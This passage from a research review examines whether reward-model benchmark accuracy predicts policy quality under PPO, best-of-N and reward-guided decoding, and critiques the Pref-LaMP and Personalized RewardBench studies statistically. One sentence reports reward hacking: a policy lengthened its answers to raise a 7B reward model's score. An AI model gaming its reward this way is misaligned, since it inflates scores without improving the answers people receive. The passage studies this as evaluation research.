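To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, using another reward model as the measure of true quality. One of the six ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores. It improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the improvement had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with reward variance and −0.54 with accuracy on a standard set of pairs. Because the team tested only six models and built one of them to be accurate and slow, the experiment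 shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Accuracy still matters because, if training is long enough, policies trained with inaccurate reward models stop improving sooner and may get worse. For best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

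Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with the same four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies cannot predict these differences.

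*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, has the largest set of training runs. The researchers trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and showed that some errors help. If a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one, an accurate reward for the mediocre answer can keep the policy writing it for a long time, and scoring it too low lets the policy find the excellent one. They devised a version of accuracy that does not penalize errors that are unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted how much the policies improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

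*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy. The scores tracked a reward model's overall quality, but its susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, whereas length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

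### Reward-guided decoding and policy accuracy

These studies all assume one standard of quality for everyone. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a high test score predicts what the system will write when the reward model is tuned to individual users. They argue that training a separate policy for each user would cost too much and that best-of-N is too slow, which leaves reward-guided decoding as the practical option.

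In this method, the reward model influences the answer while the policy is writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens and gives each a combined score:

log-probability of the token + w × reward for the text so far with the token added

The system multiplies each token's reward by a weight w, adds the result to the token's log-probability, and writes the token with the highest total. Suppose one token has a log-probability of −1.0 and a reward of 0.2, and another has −1.4 and 0.8. With w = 1, the totals are −0.8 and −0.6, so the system writes the second token. With w = 0.5, they are −0.9 and −1.0, so it writes the first, as it would without a reward model.

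Most reward models learn from complete answers, so they may be poor at scoring half a sentence. Rezk and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate test, policy accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the combined score favours the chosen answer. It tests the scoring rule the system will use, but on finished answers that the system did not write.

Reward model accuracy and policy accuracy were both measured on users who had taken no part in the main training. In TLDR, a set of Reddit summaries, the users differ in a simple two-way preference about style. Kendall's correlation between the two accuracies was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. This correlation is the share of method pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share they order differently, so 0.08 means that the reward model with the higher accuracy also had the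 higher policy accuracy in only 54% of comparisons.

LoRE did well on both measures. It learns a few reward functions that all users share and a set of weights for each user. Its accuracy was 83%. Its policy accuracy was 81%, compared with 62 to 65% for the policy without a reward model. A method with a small network for each user had 77% accuracy, but its policy accuracy was 50 to 55%, so adding its reward lowered the policy's accuracy.

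On PRISM, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.29, and no personalised method was as accurate as an ordinary reward model with no information about the user. Rezk and colleagues stress that variational preference learning had the highest policy accuracy despite being almost 10 points less accurate than the ordinary model. But in their detailed results, it led by 2 points or less with the two smaller policies, and the ordinary model was slightly ahead with the two larger ones.

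The study found no reliable link, but it compared too few methods to rule out a moderate one. The TLDR results include both kinds of accuracy for eight methods, and with eight, a Kendall correlation has to reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Near-equal titles on Pref-LaMP

Policy accuracy doesn't show for certain what a policy will write, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset that includes the users' own writing. The users are researchers, the prompt is a paper's abstract, and the chosen answer is the title the researcher gave it. The policy writes its own title, and the team measures how close it comes to the real one, mainly with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and runs from 0 to 100.

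The table shows results for the largest policy, which has 7 billion parameters. The win rate is how often each reward model gives a higher score to the title it guided than to one written without guidance.

| Method | Accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no user information | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary reward model, averaged over all tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
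| GenARM, built to score single tokens | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| Small network per user, averaged | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.9 | 69.9% |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF, another personalised method | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| *Without a reward model* | | | | |
| Policy alone | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 | – |
| Examples retrieved for the abstract | – | – | 48.9 | – |

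LoRE and the ordinary reward model differed by almost 20 points in accuracy, but their titles scored the same. PReF's accuracy was barely better than guessing, yet its titles scored only 0.2 points lower. The model with the highest policy accuracy produced the lowest-scoring titles in the table. Across all the methods and four policy sizes, both kinds of accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1, between −0.02 and −0.16.

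The win rates are not evidence of quality, because guided decoding chooses tokens to raise the reward model's score and the same model then scores the result. GenARM scored its own titles higher 99.8% of the time, although they were slightly further from the researchers' titles than those the policy wrote alone.

For the two larger policies, putting a few example titles in the prompt worked better than any reward model. With retrieved examples, the lead over the best reward model was 1.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.9 at 7 billion, less than the 3 to 5 points claimed in the abstract. For the two smaller policies, the best reward models were ahead by about 1.5 points. Rezk and colleagues advise developers to use retrieved examples from 3 billion parameters up. That advice is sound for this task, and any study of a tunable reward model should include the same baseline.

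### How far Pref-LaMP supports the wider claim

Rezk and colleagues conclude that the field has been improving a test score that does not predict results. Pref-LaMP is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its preference pairs may have little to do with personal taste. Each rejected title comes from another researcher's paper on a similar subject. If an abstract is about how proteins fold and the rejected title is about how they bind, a reward model can pick the right title without knowing anything about the author. That would explain why the ordinary reward model did so well.

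It would also explain why accuracy made no difference to the titles. The policy has read the abstract, so it already writes about the right subject, and a reward model that recognizes the subject has nothing to add. A model that was equally accurate about an author's style might be more useful. (The team had a good reason for using human titles. When a language model wrote the rejected ones, a simple classifier could detect them by their style.)

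The near-equal scores are suspicious for another reason. With three quite different reward models, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 45.47 on ROUGE-1 each time, and its scores on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, agreed to within 0.01. The titles may have been almost identical. That could happen if the reward had too little weight to change which tokens were chosen, as with w = 0.5 in the example above. Testing several weights would show whether accuracy really doesn't matter or whether the system was hardly using the reward model.

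Word overlap is also a narrow measure of success. "Cheap tests for reward models" and "Low-cost evaluation of preference scorers" mean much the same but have no words in common, and a researcher might have been happy with either. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* found that two word-overlap measures ranked the same text best out of 64 for only 12 to 37% of prompts.

The same paper used best-of-N on nine datasets, including one of scholarly titles from the collection on which Pref-LaMP is based. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 texts for each prompt. Four general reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose among them with the user's profile in their input. The best of the four captured at most 23% of the gain from always picking the text closest to the user's own on any of the datasets, and less than 12% on eight of them. When the team trained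 the Skywork model further on texts scored by their closeness to what users had written, it chose better on all nine datasets. A reward model tuned on the right examples can thus improve what a 7-billion-parameter policy delivers, at least by this measure, though here too no users judged the texts.

Rezk and colleagues tested only guided decoding, with reward models of up to half a billion parameters and policies of up to 7 billion. The advantage of putting examples in the prompt grew with policy size, so it may well be larger for current models, but they did not test this.

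### The downstream study of Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about their own benchmark, whose chosen answers cover the points that a particular user wanted. They describe accuracy on it as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. They tested this with six scalar reward models and a policy of half a billion parameters, using both best-of-16 selection and PPO. A larger language model then graded the policy's answers by how well they covered the user's points.

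The table gives averages over the benchmark's three domains, with each model's rank in brackets. The policy scored 0.136 without any reward model.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
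| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

The least accurate reward model on Ma and colleagues' benchmark did little better than guessing, yet it came second in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and result is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench are between 0.03 and 0.14, so Ma and colleagues' benchmark appears to predict results better.

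With six models, however, Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A random ordering of the six would reach at least 0.26 about one time in three and at least 0.37 about one time in four. Removing a single model also changes the correlations substantially. They would be 0.70 and 0.90 without InternLM2-1.8B, and −0.30 and −0.10 without InternLM2-7B.

Ma and colleagues say that confidence intervals confirm their rankings. Those intervals show that about 1,000 preference pairs per domain measure each model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. They don't show whether the same pattern would appear with six other reward models. Making the correlation more certain would require more reward models, because adding preference pairs would only narrow the intervals.

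The benchmark does much better on normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of a ranking, but its high score reflects little more than ranking the best model first. It scores 0.92 for best-of-16, while its rivals score 0.66 and 0.70. In this version of NDCG, the best of the six models counts for 63 points, the next for 31 and the last for 1, so any order with the best model first would score at least 0.90. A random order would average 0.70 and has a one in six chance of putting the best model first.

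The grading also favours this benchmark over its rivals, because Ma and colleagues graded the policy's answers against the same lists of points they had used to write the benchmark's chosen answers, while the rivals' labels come from people's choices on other sites. The PPO runs also look unstable. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions and 0.022 on society questions, and two of the six policies were worse on average after training than before.

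A more basic limit is that the study compares the six models only with one another, and without the user's profile in their input, they are all general reward models. Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model that adapts better to users on a test also produces answers that suit them better.

*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, shows how to report such a result. It gives the correlation between its ranking and best-of-N results as 0.70, with a 3.6% probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance. For RewardBench 2 in the same test, the figures are 0.63 and 6.7%. They come from nine reward models, which is enough to suggest that the benchmark has some predictive value but far too few to show that it predicts better than RewardBench 2.

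### What a conclusive study would need

The most obvious need is to test more reward models. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 30 models, and a correlation of 0.37 requires nearly 60. Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another would require even more. The models should also be close enough in quality that a developer might struggle to choose between them, since almost any test can distinguish a good reward model from a broken one.

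The study should train several policies with each reward model, because the best reward model varies from policy to policy, and it should repeat each combination. Thirty reward models and four policies, with three runs of each combination, make 360 training runs. That is a lot, but Shang and colleagues did 156 with policies of up to 3 billion parameters. The study should also cover best-of-N and guided decoding, with several reward weights, and compare all these methods with a policy that has examples of the user's choices or writing in its prompt.

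People should judge the tuned system's answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies with different reward models and put the answers to a vote on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, they found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that did worse in the vote. Such votes measure general appeal, so for tunable reward models, the judge has to be the user whose preferences the system was supposed to learn. Each user could compare an answer tuned to them with one tuned to somebody else and one not tuned to anyone. If users like the answers tuned to them and those tuned to somebody else equally well, the reward model has improved the answers in general without adapting them to anyone.

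A test of whether calibration matters would need a different set of reward models, matched in accuracy and reward variance but not in calibration. It would also need a system that uses the models' confidence, for instance by sending low-confidence pairs to a stronger judge.
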